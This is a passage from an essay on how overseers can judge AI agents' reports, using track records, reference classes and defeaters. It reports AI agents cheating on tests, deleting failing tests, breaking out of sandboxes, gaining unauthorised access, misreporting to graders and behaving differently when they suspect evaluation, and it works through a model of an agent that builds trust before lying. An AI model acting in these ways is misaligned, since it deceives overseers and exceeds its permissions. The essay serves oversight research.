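Hume reached a similar conclusion about miracles. He held that no testimony can establish one unless the testimony's falsehood would be "more miraculous, than the event which he relates". On one natural reading, the hearer should compare the probability that the event happened and the witness reported it with the probability that it didn't happen and the witness reported it anyway. If a source is equally accurate on true and false cases, its report is more likely true than false only if its error rate is lower than the prior probability of the event. An agent reporting a backdoor with a prior probability of one in 1,000 would need an error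 rate below 0.1%, and by the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 clean outputs to show this. For the reviewer to be 99% confident in the report, the error rate would have to be about one in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 clean outputs to show.

Richard Price, a contemporary of Hume, replied that people rightly believe a newspaper's report of a lottery result, however improbable that result was beforehand. Suppose there are 10,000 tickets and the newspaper prints the wrong number 1% of the time. If it reports that ticket 4,371 won, the report is 99% likely to be true. Hume's comparison may seem to favour disbelief, because the 1% error rate is far higher than the ticket's one-in-10,000 chance of winning. But when the newspaper makes a mistake, it could print any of 9,999 wrong numbers, so it will very rarely print 4,371 wrongly.

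Price's example doesn't refute the comparison, but it shows that the relevant error rate is the chance of this particular false report. An agent that names five failing tests out of 412 would be unlikely to pick exactly those five by accident. But a careless agent, or one that misreports to win approval, would write "All 412 tests passed" every time, so false reports will tend to take that form.

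George Campbell, an eighteenth-century minister, accused Hume of arguing in a circle, because Hume's confidence that miracles don't happen rests on accepting some people's testimony and discounting other people's. Whether or not this objection succeeds against Hume, a similar problem arises in practice if the figure of one backdoor per 1,000 changes comes from the same agent's earlier scans. The reviewer is then relying on the agent's earlier reports to judge its new one. More recently, the philosopher John Earman argued that Hume's reasoning shows a poor grasp of probability, while Robert Fogelin and William Vanderburgh replied that such critics misread him. The backdoor calculation is correct whichever of them is right about Hume.

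### How a novice can use an expert's record

Somebody has to judge whether past outputs were right to build a track record, and a reviewer who isn't a programmer may be unable to do this. Goldman considers the same difficulty for a novice choosing between two experts. The novice might look at the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials and other appraisals of them, signs of bias, and their track records. Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these, but assessing them seems to require the knowledge that makes someone an expert.

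His solution is that novices may be unable to check a statement at one time but able to check it later. Ordinary people today can only guess whether there will be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone outside there on that day will know. If someone's predictions of this kind repeatedly come true, novices can infer that the predictor has some special knowledge, even if they have no idea how it works. Similarly, someone who could never diagnose a faulty air conditioner can see that it runs again after a repair.

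A reviewer with no programming skill could rerun the tests, or watch whether payments went through after a release. Watching is less useful for checking the claim that a change is "safe to release", because a slow leak of card numbers might never be discovered.

Goldman adds that success is most impressive when guessing would rarely work. A doctor who picks the right medicine from tens of thousands probably wasn't just lucky, whereas a yes-or-no answer is easy to guess. Test reports can also be easy to guess. If 95% of the company's test runs are clean, a program that always printed "all tests passed" would be right 95% of the time without examining anything. An agent with a 95% record may be no better than that program, so the reviewer should check in particular how often the agent reported a failure when there was one.

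Goldman concedes that novices often cannot get an expert's track record. A juror, for example, can't investigate the expert witnesses. But once novices have verified a few experts, those experts can train others or vouch for them, so a few checked records can support trust in a larger group.

Huang argues in *Track Records* that even fully public track records can fail to identify experts. Huang simulated a community of scientists who each toss the same biased coin once per round and try to estimate its bias. Everyone can see how accurate the others' past predictions were. In one version, the scientists rank one another by these records but rely only on their own tosses. In the other, they also adopt, to varying degrees, the opinions of those with the best records. The community in the second version ended up less accurate, and its most respected members were less likely to be its most accurate,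 because the scientists settled too early on the views of a few.

The simulation is highly simplified, and it doesn't undermine a record that the reviewer builds by rerunning tests. It is more relevant to a company whose agents read and defer to one another's reports. An agent with a lucky start could shape the others' conclusions, and the others' records would partly reflect its opinions.

### Biased records

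A long record can mislead if the people who compiled it checked only easy outputs. Suppose an agent writes 900 reports on simple changes, of which 0.2% are wrong, and 100 on difficult changes, of which 10% are wrong. If staff check 300 of the simple ones because those are quick to check, they have a 55% chance of finding no errors. If they instead draw 300 at random from all 1,000, the chance is about 3%. A clean record from the simple reports puts an upper limit on the error rate for simple changes only.

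Anyone who can choose the tasks has considerable influence over the track record. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) gathered published results for AI agents on several benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The median failure rate was 27.2% on one benchmark and 76.7% on another. Different agents took the two tests, so difficulty may not explain the whole gap. Huang points out that selection can also make a good source look bad, since a top scientist may take on only the hardest questions.

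Failures can also go unreported. *Missing data as data* compares two cities where no resident who answered reported a burglary. Burglary is at least rare in the city where 99% of residents answered, but much less follows about the city where only 10% did. When a medical study mentions no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the investigators looked for them, how many patients they studied and for how long. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance advises against estimating how common a side effect is from the reports that people happen to send in.

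The rule of three needs a matching correction. If each error has only a probability *d* of being found, *n* outputs with no known errors support an upper limit of about 3/(*n*·*d*) on the error rate. With 300 outputs and a check that catches half of all errors, the limit is 2%. If the company only waits for complaints, and one error in ten leads to a complaint, the limit is 10%.

A track record is weakest as evidence when the source keeps it. If an unreliable agent would write the same spotless log as a reliable one, the log is no evidence of reliability, however long it is. People and companies can also slant the records they control. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have funded studies of more promising drugs,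 so the gap may not be due to distortion alone, but it is large enough to make a vendor's own figures hard to accept without question.

AI developers often publish too little for anyone to check their results. Kaur reviewed nine of their public documents and found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outputs and trials.

Corrections can also make a track record overstate an agent's reliability. Magnus observes that when a chatbot stops giving an answer that people have publicly ridiculed, it may have improved in general, or its developers may have patched only that answer. An overseer should therefore test a repaired agent on new cases, because success on the old ones may reflect only the patch.

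A company can avoid much of this by numbering every report when the agent submits it, so nobody can quietly drop the failures. Separate software can then draw reports at random for checking and store the results where neither the agent nor its vendor can edit them.

### Reading a record step by step

Suppose a vendor advertises an agent with 1,000 reports of a clean run and no known errors. A reviewer could work through the claim as follows.

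1. Find out whose record it is. Results from an earlier version of the agent, or from a different setting, may not carry over.
2. Count the checks. If the vendor's customers checked 400 reports, chosen at random, and nobody checked the rest, then *n* is 400 and the limit on the error rate is 0.75%.
3. Allow for related cases. If the 400 reports came in groups of four, with a correlation of 0.2 within each group, they are worth about 250 independent ones, and the limit rises to 1.2%.
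4. Allow for missed errors. If the checks catch 90% of errors, the limit rises to about 1.3%, so a cautious value for *r*₁ is 98.7%.
5. Try a less favourable prior. If the decision changes, the record is too short to settle it.
6. Compare the result with what an uninformative source would achieve. If 95% of runs are clean anyway, this record justifies raising confidence from 95% to 98.7%. For a report of something rare, use the backdoor calculation instead.
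7. Allow for doubt about the author. If the reviewer is 99% sure that this agent wrote the new report, and anyone else would be right half the time, its credibility is about 98.2%.

There is still up to a 1.8% chance that the report is false, so for a change to payment software the reviewer may well rerun the tests.

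## Checking that the track record applies to the output at hand

When a reviewer puts an agent's accuracy at 98.7%, that figure covers only the reports that somebody checked. Applying it to the next report assumes that the new report resembles the checked ones.

Every output belongs to many groups at once. The coding agent's latest report belongs with reports by AI systems, by the company's forty agents, by the same model version, and on changes to the settlement database, which records what the company owes each merchant. Each group has its own error rate, and the reviewer has to decide which group's past reports to use to estimate the reliability of this one. Philosophers call such a group a reference class, and they call the problem of choosing one the reference class problem.

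### One output, many error rates

In *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, the logician John Venn considered a case in which living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics can be correct, yet they point to opposite conclusions about whether John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis, should move there.

Figures that the security startup Gray Swan published in December 2026 raise the same problem for AI agents. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, or reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store, deleted a large file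 another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. An overseer who knows only that an agent runs on one of the two Google models, and that the two are equally likely, should expect cheating in about 35% of runs. That is the right estimate given so little information, but it is far from either model's own rate. If four in five such agents ran on Neon instead, the estimate would be 19%.

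Even when the reviewer knows the exact model, its score is an average across scenarios. A model would score 4% if it cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24, or if it cheated in 4% of runs of every scenario. In the first case, the 4% would badly understate the risk if the reviewer's task resembled the one bad scenario. Models also rank differently on different hazards. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

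The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed in *The Theory of Probability* (1949) using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics are available. The advice is sensible, but narrow classes contain few cases. The agent may have written 300 checked reports, of which only two concerned the settlement database.

When an agent has few reports of the relevant kind, a reviewer can start from the error rate in a broader class and give the agent's own record more weight as it grows. In an invented example, 12% of other agents' reports on database changes were wrong, and the reviewer counts that record as 25 reports, three of them wrong. This agent's two correct database reports bring the estimate to 3/27, or 11%. Fifty correct ones would bring it to 3/75, or 4%. The other agents' record should count as fewer than 25 reports if agents differ widely. If this agent has also done better than the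 others on ordinary changes, the reviewer has some reason to start below 12%.

### A new version under an old name

Anthropic tested several Claude models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment with gaps that a model could exploit. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. An overseer who applied the older model's record to the newer one would have overestimated the rate of this behaviour more than twelvefold.

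Later versions aren't always safer in every respect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes the model's results on the company's standard safety evaluations as mixed compared with those of Mythos 5. An overseer therefore can't assume that a new version is at least as reliable as the old version's record suggests.

Even a report on the right version may describe an earlier snapshot of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a summary of its tests of Mythos 5.2 on the day of the model's release (METR, 2026). The observations in the summary dated from 23 September, nearly seven weeks earlier, and concerned a snapshot that METR called "Model 3 Early" in another report.

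A single product name can also cover several models at once. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that both products use the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards. Pogorelec reports that when those safeguards block a request about cybersecurity, Anthropic serves an answer from the older Opus 4.8. If the payments company's agent ran on Fable and tried to attack its own login page to test it, the answer might come from Opus 4.8, and Fable's coding record would then be the wrong one to consult. Logs and signatures help identify the version here only if they also record such substitutions.

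### Different instructions and surroundings

A model's error rate can change without any change to the model. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% legitimately, so about 37% of the passes involved cheating. Some models searched the internet for published solutions, and some read the answer from the test system's files.

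The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut Kouremetis's measure of the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. But cheating increased in four models, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the test system. A company that adds "do not cheat" to a system prompt should therefore expect an improvement, but it needs a new track record to know whether its own agent improved. It should also look for kinds of cheating it hadn't found before.

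The auditing method affects the figures too, so two records are comparable only if the people who compiled them looked equally hard for the same thing. Kouremetis contrasts his results with an earlier audit by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which found cheating in 0.3% of logs from a related benchmark. NIST's figure is a share of all logs, while his is a share of passes only. Different models and detection methods could account for more of the gap. In describing its review of historical logs, NIST warned that its figures reflect what its tool detected and are not absolute claims about any model.

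Tools matter as much as instructions, because an agent can't misuse internet access it doesn't have. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had switched on internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. That 21% rate is alarming, but it is specific to that combination of task, access and missing safeguards.

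The choice of class can change a rate greatly, and Anthropic's own logs are an example. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. A first search found three of them in about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests where the company believed the model could have reached the internet, which is a rate of one in 47,000. The company later found the fourth in transcripts that this search had missed. A wider search, of some 481 million transcripts from testing and training, found all four incidents again but nothing else as severe. That lowers the rate to one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity for such an incident, so they are weak evidence of what it does when it has one.

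All four incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. This is fairly reassuring for a company whose agents work in other conditions, though it would be more reassuring if the transcripts had come from customers' ordinary work.

### Harder tasks than the ones people checked

If an agent's record contains both easy and difficult tasks, the reviewer can use the agent's error rate on tasks about as difficult as the new one. This doesn't work when the new task is harder than anything in the record.

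Size alone can make a task harder. If an agent had a 0.1% chance of missing a problem in each file it changes, independently of the others, it would have a 1% chance of missing at least one problem in a ten-file change and a 26% chance in a 300-file change. An agent could therefore have a spotless record on ten-file changes and still miss something in about a quarter of 300-file changes.

Results on real tasks may get worse faster than this, because files interact, or more slowly, because many edits in a large change are repetitive. The reviewer can find out by plotting past errors against the size of the change, but only up to the largest change anyone has checked.

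### Models that suspect a test

A track record from tests applies to ordinary work only if the source behaves the same way in both. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this "evaluation invariance". It is hard to confirm for recent models, which often recognise tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) found that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

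A model can consider that it might be being tested without changing what it does. Anthropic tried to measure whether behaviour changed by having an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal computations examine transcripts of automated audits. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that signs of treating the situation as a test were connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

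That missing estimate could matter a great deal. Suppose a model misreports 1% of the time when it suspects it is being tested and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects this in 96% of tests but only 20% of ordinary work, it will misreport about 1.4% of the time in tests and 8.2% of the time in ordinary work. Running more tests of the same sort would only measure the 1.4% more precisely. The useful cases are the tests in which the model doesn't suspect it is being tested, and 500 tests would contain about 20 of them.

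Test results could also make a model look worse than it would be in ordinary work. In the four incidents from Anthropic's logs, the models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A model that believes this may do things that it wouldn't do to a real company. Without a measurement of how the belief affects behavior, the overseer doesn't know which way to correct the record. The same doubt applies to the fall from 39% to 3.1% in the sandbox test.

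### Training that works only in some contexts

Developers train models to be honest partly by rewarding honest answers in a range of situations. This training may not produce a general habit, so a model's honesty in conversation may be weak evidence that its test reports are honest. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

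If an agent's honesty depends on which situations its training covered, its record on one kind of work is weak evidence about another, even when the version and instructions are the same. An agent might readily admit in a chat that it doesn't know a historical date and still write "all 412 tests passed" when nine failed, because its training covered only the first situation.

An agent's bad behaviour may carry over from minor tasks to major ones more readily than its good behaviour. Faisal reports an August 2026 Anthropic finding that models which learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour. Cawley (2026) draws a similar inference in the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Cheating on a minor task is therefore a reason to distrust the agent on major ones, but honesty on minor tasks may be a much weaker reason to trust it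 there.

### Accuracy as a way of gaining trust

A con artist may repay several small loans promptly so that the victim will agree to a large one. An AI system, or the company selling it, could build a track record the same way, by reporting accurately while little is at stake, and then make a false report when it would achieve the most.

Suppose the reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that an agent is strategic in this sense. An ordinary agent's reports are right 99.9% of the time. A strategic agent matches that on minor changes, but half of its reports on major changes are false. Since both kinds of agent would produce the same record on minor changes, the chance that the agent is strategic is still 5% whether the record contains 300 clean reports or 30,000. The reviewer should therefore be 97.4% confident in the agent's first report on a major change.

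A longer record helps more if strategic agents sometimes misjudge the stakes. If they file one extra false report per 1,000 minor changes, and checks always catch it, 300 clean reports would lower the 5% to 3.8%, and 3,000 would lower it to 0.3%. Past reports on major changes help most, but they are usually scarce. If only six of 300 clean reports concerned major changes, those six would rule out only misreporting rates above 39%.

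A long clean record can also create the opportunity for deception. Let *G* be what a source gains when a false report passes, *L* what it loses when someone catches it, and *c* the chance of being caught. Misreporting pays when

(1 − *c*)·*G* > *c*·*L*.

If *G* and *L* are equal, it is worthwhile whenever *c* is below 50%. A company that reruns every test for a new agent, but only one in ten after 300 clean reports, lets *c* fall from nearly 100% to 10%, so a patient source would wait for report 301. The company can remove the incentive to wait by basing how often it checks on the importance of each change instead of the length of the record.

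An agent could produce this pattern without a long-term plan or even a memory of earlier reports. Training might teach it to misreport whenever a check looks unlikely, because false reports earned rewards only in those cases. If the company checks minor changes and trusts the agent on major ones, the result would look the same as deliberate patience.

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models AISI tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. Faisal describes how, in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages in search of ways to deceive a benchmark's automatic scorer. These cases show that models will sometimes mislead whoever is grading them. Neither shows a model behaving well for months in order to earn trust, so 5%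 may be far too high for a routine coding agent, but a clean record on minor changes would not be a good reason to lower it.

### When a record does carry over

A fixed model version uses the same weights on every run, so it doesn't get tired or change its habits from week to week, as an employee might. If its instructions, tools and tasks also stay much the same, its error rate should be fairly stable, and last month's record is good evidence about today's outputs.

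Closely related models often perform alike too. In Gray Swan's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 0.8% and 1.1% of runs, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%. But Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. A related model's record is therefore a reasonable starting estimate for a new agent, but an overseer should replace it as the agent's own record grows.

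The company can test whether a record is stable by using one part of it to predict another. If random checks found four errors in the first 400 reports and five in the next 400, the earlier record predicted the later one well. This test can miss moderate changes. If the error rate had doubled from 1% to 2% halfway through, the second 400 reports would still have contained five errors or fewer about 19% of the time.

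Repeated random samples of ordinary work give the best record for predicting that work, because they include the same agent version, instructions, tools and mix of tasks that the reviewer deals with. If the company chooses which reports to check only after the agent has written them, nothing in a given task can reveal that someone will check it. The agent might still suspect a test, but it would do so equally often in checked and unchecked reports.

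User complaints can't replace these samples. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 unverified user reports of misbehaving agents, of which 45, or 1.2%, involve tampering with tests. These reports suggest that tampering happens outside laboratories but, like the side-effect reports people send to drug regulators, don't show how common the problem is.

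### Matching the record to the test report

The agent now reports that all 412 tests passed on a major change to the settlement database and that the change is safe to release. The company has checked 300 of its earlier reports at random and found no errors. Before relying on them, the reviewer should confirm the following matches:

1. **Version.** The log should show the same model version for the record and the new report, with no substitute model answering part of the task.
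2. **Instructions.** The system prompt should be the same, or differ only in ways that couldn't plausibly affect accuracy.
3. **Tools and access.** The agent should have the same test runner, permissions and internet access as before.
4. **Claim.** The 300 checks covered test counts. They are no evidence about "safe to release".
5. **Task.** The record should include database changes of about this size.
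6. **Stakes.** It should include changes where a false report would have done comparable harm.
7. **Conditions of checking.** The checked reports should come from ordinary work, not from exercises that the agent could recognise as tests.

Each requirement may shrink the usable track record. For one invented case, the table shows the highest error rate consistent with the remaining clean reports at 95% confidence.

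| Reports that count | Number | Error rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| All checked reports | 300 | 1% |
| Same version | 220 | 1.4% |
| Same version, instructions and tools | 150 | 2% |
| As above, on database changes | 30 | 10% |
| As above, on major changes | 6 | 39% |

The reviewer doesn't have to use the last row for every purpose. If the only new instruction asks for shorter reports, the 70 reports from before it are probably still relevant, and the agent's work on other tasks is also some evidence about careless errors. But for deliberate misreporting, the six reports on major changes are nearly all the evidence. Rerunning the 412 tests would settle the count for this release and add a seventh report to that evidence.

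## Looking for reasons that cancel the trust

Suppose the reviewer starts out 95% confident that all 412 tests passed, because 95% of the company's test runs are clean. The agent's report arrives, and after matching the agent's record to it, the reviewer is 98.7% confident. Then a colleague brings news that casts doubt on the report. How far the reviewer's confidence should fall depends on which part of the reasoning the news undermines.

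### Rebutting and undercutting

News of this kind is a defeater, like Sam's reasons for doubting the alien's diary. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock divides defeaters into two kinds. In his example, someone who has seen many swans, all white, concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, then tells him that some are not. Herbert's statement is a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false.

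Next Simon, who is very reliable, says, "Don't believe Herbert. He is incompetent." Simon doesn't dispute that Herbert made the claim, and he gives no reason to think it false, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident. But Herbert's word is no longer a good reason to believe the claim. Simon's remark is an undercutting defeater, which means it removes the evidence's support for the conclusion. Herbert's claim was itself a defeater for the original belief about swans, so that belief is justified again.

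If the reviewer learns that the agent's reports are worthless, this undercuts the report, and the reviewer's confidence should go back to 95%. It shouldn't go lower, because a worthless report is no evidence that a test failed. A rebutting defeater, such as a log showing a failed test, could take it close to zero.

Many defeaters weaken a justification without cancelling it. Graham and Lyons point out in *The Structure of Defeat* that Pollock's classic definitions don't allow for this, and they offer simpler ones that do. For example, if the reviewer learns that the agent is wrong in 3% of its clean reports on database changes, the reviewer's confidence in such a report falls from 98.7% to 97%.

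Two sources can also defeat each other. Pollock imagines people in a windowless room. Jones tells them it is raining, and Smith tells them it isn't. If both speakers are reliable and the listeners know nothing else, Pollock thinks the listeners should withhold belief. Provenance could break the tie, for example by showing that only Smith had been outside.

An overseer who relies on a signed report first infers from the signature who wrote it, then infers from the author's word that the statement is true. Simon's remark is a reason to doubt the second inference, while a suspected forgery is a reason to doubt the first and doesn't affect the agent's reputation.

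### Doubts the reviewer has, and doubts the reviewer should have

Jennifer Lackey, who devised the alien diary, distinguishes doubts that a hearer has, which she calls doxastic defeaters, from doubts that a hearer ought to have, which she calls normative defeaters. In one of her cases, an otherwise reliable optometrist wrongly tells Alice that her eyesight is almost completely unreliable. Alice refuses to believe him, for no good reason, and sees a car accident on her way out. She saw correctly, but Lackey thinks her belief that the accident happened is unjustified because she ought to have accepted the diagnosis.

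On Lackey's account, a doubt someone actually has can defeat a belief even if the doubt is irrational. Graham and Lyons object that someone with very strong evidence might acquire a contrary belief through wishful thinking or a brain tumour. It seems wrong for this to destroy the justification the evidence provides. They prefer Pollock's approach, on which only reasons can defeat a belief. This approach also handles Alice's case, since the diagnosis gives her a reason to distrust her eyes whether or not she accepts it.

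The objection seems right, so a reviewer's unexplained feeling that a report is wrong is not yet evidence against the report, though the feeling may still be worth following up. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, suggest that people deciding whether to deploy an AI system record their "felt unease" to help discover defeaters.

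Other defeaters concern the overseer's own judgement. Philosophers discuss a pilot who draws a conclusion from good evidence and then hears from ground control that she may have hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. Pilots with hypoxia feel normal but judge such evidence no better than chance. On one view, her confidence should drop to about 50%, even if ground control is mistaken and she reasoned perfectly. To explain how misleading news could have this effect, *Dispossessing Defeat* proposes that the pilot's original reasons still support her conclusion, but she can no longer rely on them competently.

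Suppose the payments company plants 20 faulty reports among the reviewer's usual work, and the reviewer approves 18 of them. This undercuts the reviewer's judgement that today's log looks fine, whether the cause is tiredness or a liking for a familiar name, but it isn't evidence about the agent. Rereading the log won't help much, because the reviewer would be relying on the same judgement. An AI reviewer that has read a planted instruction to approve the change has a similar problem, and someone else should look.

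### What provenance can do

Knowing where an output came from can give an overseer a reason not to trust it. If the log shows that the output came from an agent known to miscount tests on database changes, the overseer has reason to doubt its count. The overseer also has reason to doubt an agent's report on its own conduct, such as "I did not alter any tests", because that agent has the most to hide. Most of the models that cheated in the UK AI Security Institute's tests did not admit it when asked.

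Knowing where an output came from can also remove a reason to distrust it. On 28 February 2026, US strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths. Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves, and some opposition accounts abroad called the photograph AI-generated (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026, *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*). Later verification established that it was authentic, which removed that reason for dismissing it, though a picture of graves cannot by itself confirm the number of deaths.

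Sometimes an innocent explanation is enough to dismiss a reason for distrust. Alimardani and Rigot also describe Saeed Ismail, a young man in Gaza who was raising money online to feed his family. Accounts on the social network Bluesky accused him of being an AI creation because the English embroidered on his blanket was garbled. Misspelled English is common on mass-produced textiles, so the blanket was poor evidence of fabrication.

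Evidence of provenance can itself be undermined, as happened to Nikon's photographers when the company invalidated its certificates. Other doubts have nothing to do with provenance. If a colleague finds a failing test, rechecking the agent's signature doesn't address the failure.

### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is judging a claim by its origin when the origin has no bearing on whether the claim is true. Someone who could check each step of a mathematical proof but rejects it because a language model wrote it commits this fallacy, since the steps support the conclusion equally well whoever wrote them.

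Simon's remark about Herbert also concerns the origin of a claim, but it is sound. The only reason to believe Herbert's claim was that an ornithologist had made it, so his incompetence matters. To tell the cases apart, an overseer can ask whether their reason for believing a claim depends on its source. If the agent merely states that 412 tests passed, the reason to believe it depends on the agent. If the test runner has signed its own count and the reviewer has read it, the agent's reputation no longer affects whether the reviewer should believe that figure.

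Even a sound argument from a claim's origin usually only removes a reason to believe the claim, without giving a reason to think it false. Alimardani and Rigot write that the Iranian state has long dismissed evidence of its violence as foreign fabrication. That history was a good reason not to take the foreign minister's word for what the photograph showed, but not a good reason to conclude that the graves were fake.

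A claim's source is evidence that the claim is false only if that source tends to be wrong more often than chance would explain. For example, if an attacker forges clean reports exactly when tests fail, then learning that the attacker wrote a report is evidence that some test failed.

### The liar's dividend

In *Deep Fakes*, Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage liars gain when convincing fakes make it easier to escape blame for things they really did. For example, a person caught on video can claim that the video is a deepfake. In Pollock's terms, this is an attempt to undercut the inference from the recording to the event.

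Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, tested whether falsely calling a real video a deepfake helps a politician. They showed 182 people in Germany a real clip of one of two American state politicians slurring through a speech and told them the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a false statement that the clip was a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the politicians scored 4.4 and 4.1 when they claimed the clip was a deepfake, and about 3.0 when they apologised. Participants who read the false claim were also more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the clip.

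But that greater suspicion accounted for only about a sixth of the gain in leadership ratings. Apologising means admitting the offence, and that admission may explain much of the difference. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024), an earlier series of experiments, compared false claims about video with saying nothing, and the results were inconclusive. The tactic worked better against written reports of a scandal. There is therefore some evidence that it can discredit genuine video, but that evidence is fairly thin.

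A denial should often have little effect on a careful viewer. Suppose a politician would call a damaging video fake 99% of the time if it were fake, and 90% of the time if it were genuine. A viewer who was 95% confident the video was genuine should still be 94.5% confident after the denial. But other people may give the denial more weight, and answering it takes work. Princeton CITP's *Holding the Line* observes that dismissing something true now takes almost no effort, while verification is slow. Ferrara (2026), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, calls the extra work of establishing what happened an "epistemic tax", and warns that audiences may rationally default to suspicion.

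Authentication is a good response here because the denial is about the picture's origin. A signature made at the moment of capture can refute the claim that a computer generated the picture. A detector's estimate is weaker evidence. Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* reports that a 70% rating that an image is not AI-generated doesn't help journalists, who are more comfortable with a yes or no.

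An AI vendor that owes £10,000 for each false report of a clean run could try the same excuse and say that someone forged the report. If the agent has its own key and the customer keeps an independent log, the customer can show that the agent wrote it. Authentication then lowers trust in the agent, because the false report now counts against it.

### Five pieces of news about the test report

Suppose the report on the settlement database has a valid signature. Each item below reaches a reviewer who has heard none of the others.

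1. A colleague runs one of the 412 tests by hand, and it fails. This rebuts the claim that all 412 passed. It also undercuts the rest of the count, since an agent that was wrong about one test may be wrong about others. The reviewer can still believe that the agent wrote the report. If the colleague turns out to have tested yesterday's code, that discovery defeats the defeater, and confidence returns to 98.7%.

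2. The log shows that the tests never ran. This rebuts the statement that they passed, but only undercuts the belief that the code would pass them. If the agent skips tests regardless of the code's quality, the reviewer should still be 95% confident that it would. If the agent tends to skip tests when the code looks faulty, the figure should be lower.

3. The log shows that the agent deleted nine failing tests and then ran the remaining 412. The count survives, because all 412 did pass. The news undercuts the step from that count to "safe to release", and the nine failures are also some evidence that the change is unsafe.

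4. The company has revoked the signing key. This undercuts the step from signature to author, by an amount that depends on the reason. If the company was replacing an old key on schedule, everything survives. Suppose instead that there is a 40% chance that a thief wrote the report, and that a thief's clean reports would be true only 5% of the time. Confidence in the count then falls to about 61%. A trusted time-stamp from before the theft, or a matching entry in a log that the thief couldn't reach, would restore it.

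5. A newspaper reports that the model's developer underpaid its taxes. This defeats nothing in the test report. It may be a reason to read the developer's own published figures more sceptically, but the 98.7% came from independent checks of the agent's reports.

### Whether the reviewer has to look

A reviewer who never opens the log won't learn that the tests didn't run. Philosophers disagree about whether such a reviewer is justified in believing the report.

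On Pollock's view, only reasons that a person possesses can defeat their belief. An unread letter that would change your mind doesn't affect your justification. The reviewer's belief would therefore be justified, even though the log contains a fact that would defeat it if the reviewer knew it.

Others think that people are sometimes responsible for what they failed to find out. Madison's *On Social Defeat* discusses Sanford Goldberg's view that a fact can defeat your belief if you should have known it. A nursery worker, for instance, should know where the children are. The paper also describes Hilary Kornblith's case of a headstrong young physicist so eager for praise that he pays no attention to a colleague's devastating objection. Kornblith considers the physicist's continued belief unjustified, even though the objection never registered with him. Fricker's monitoring requirement is milder,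 since hearers don't have to investigate.

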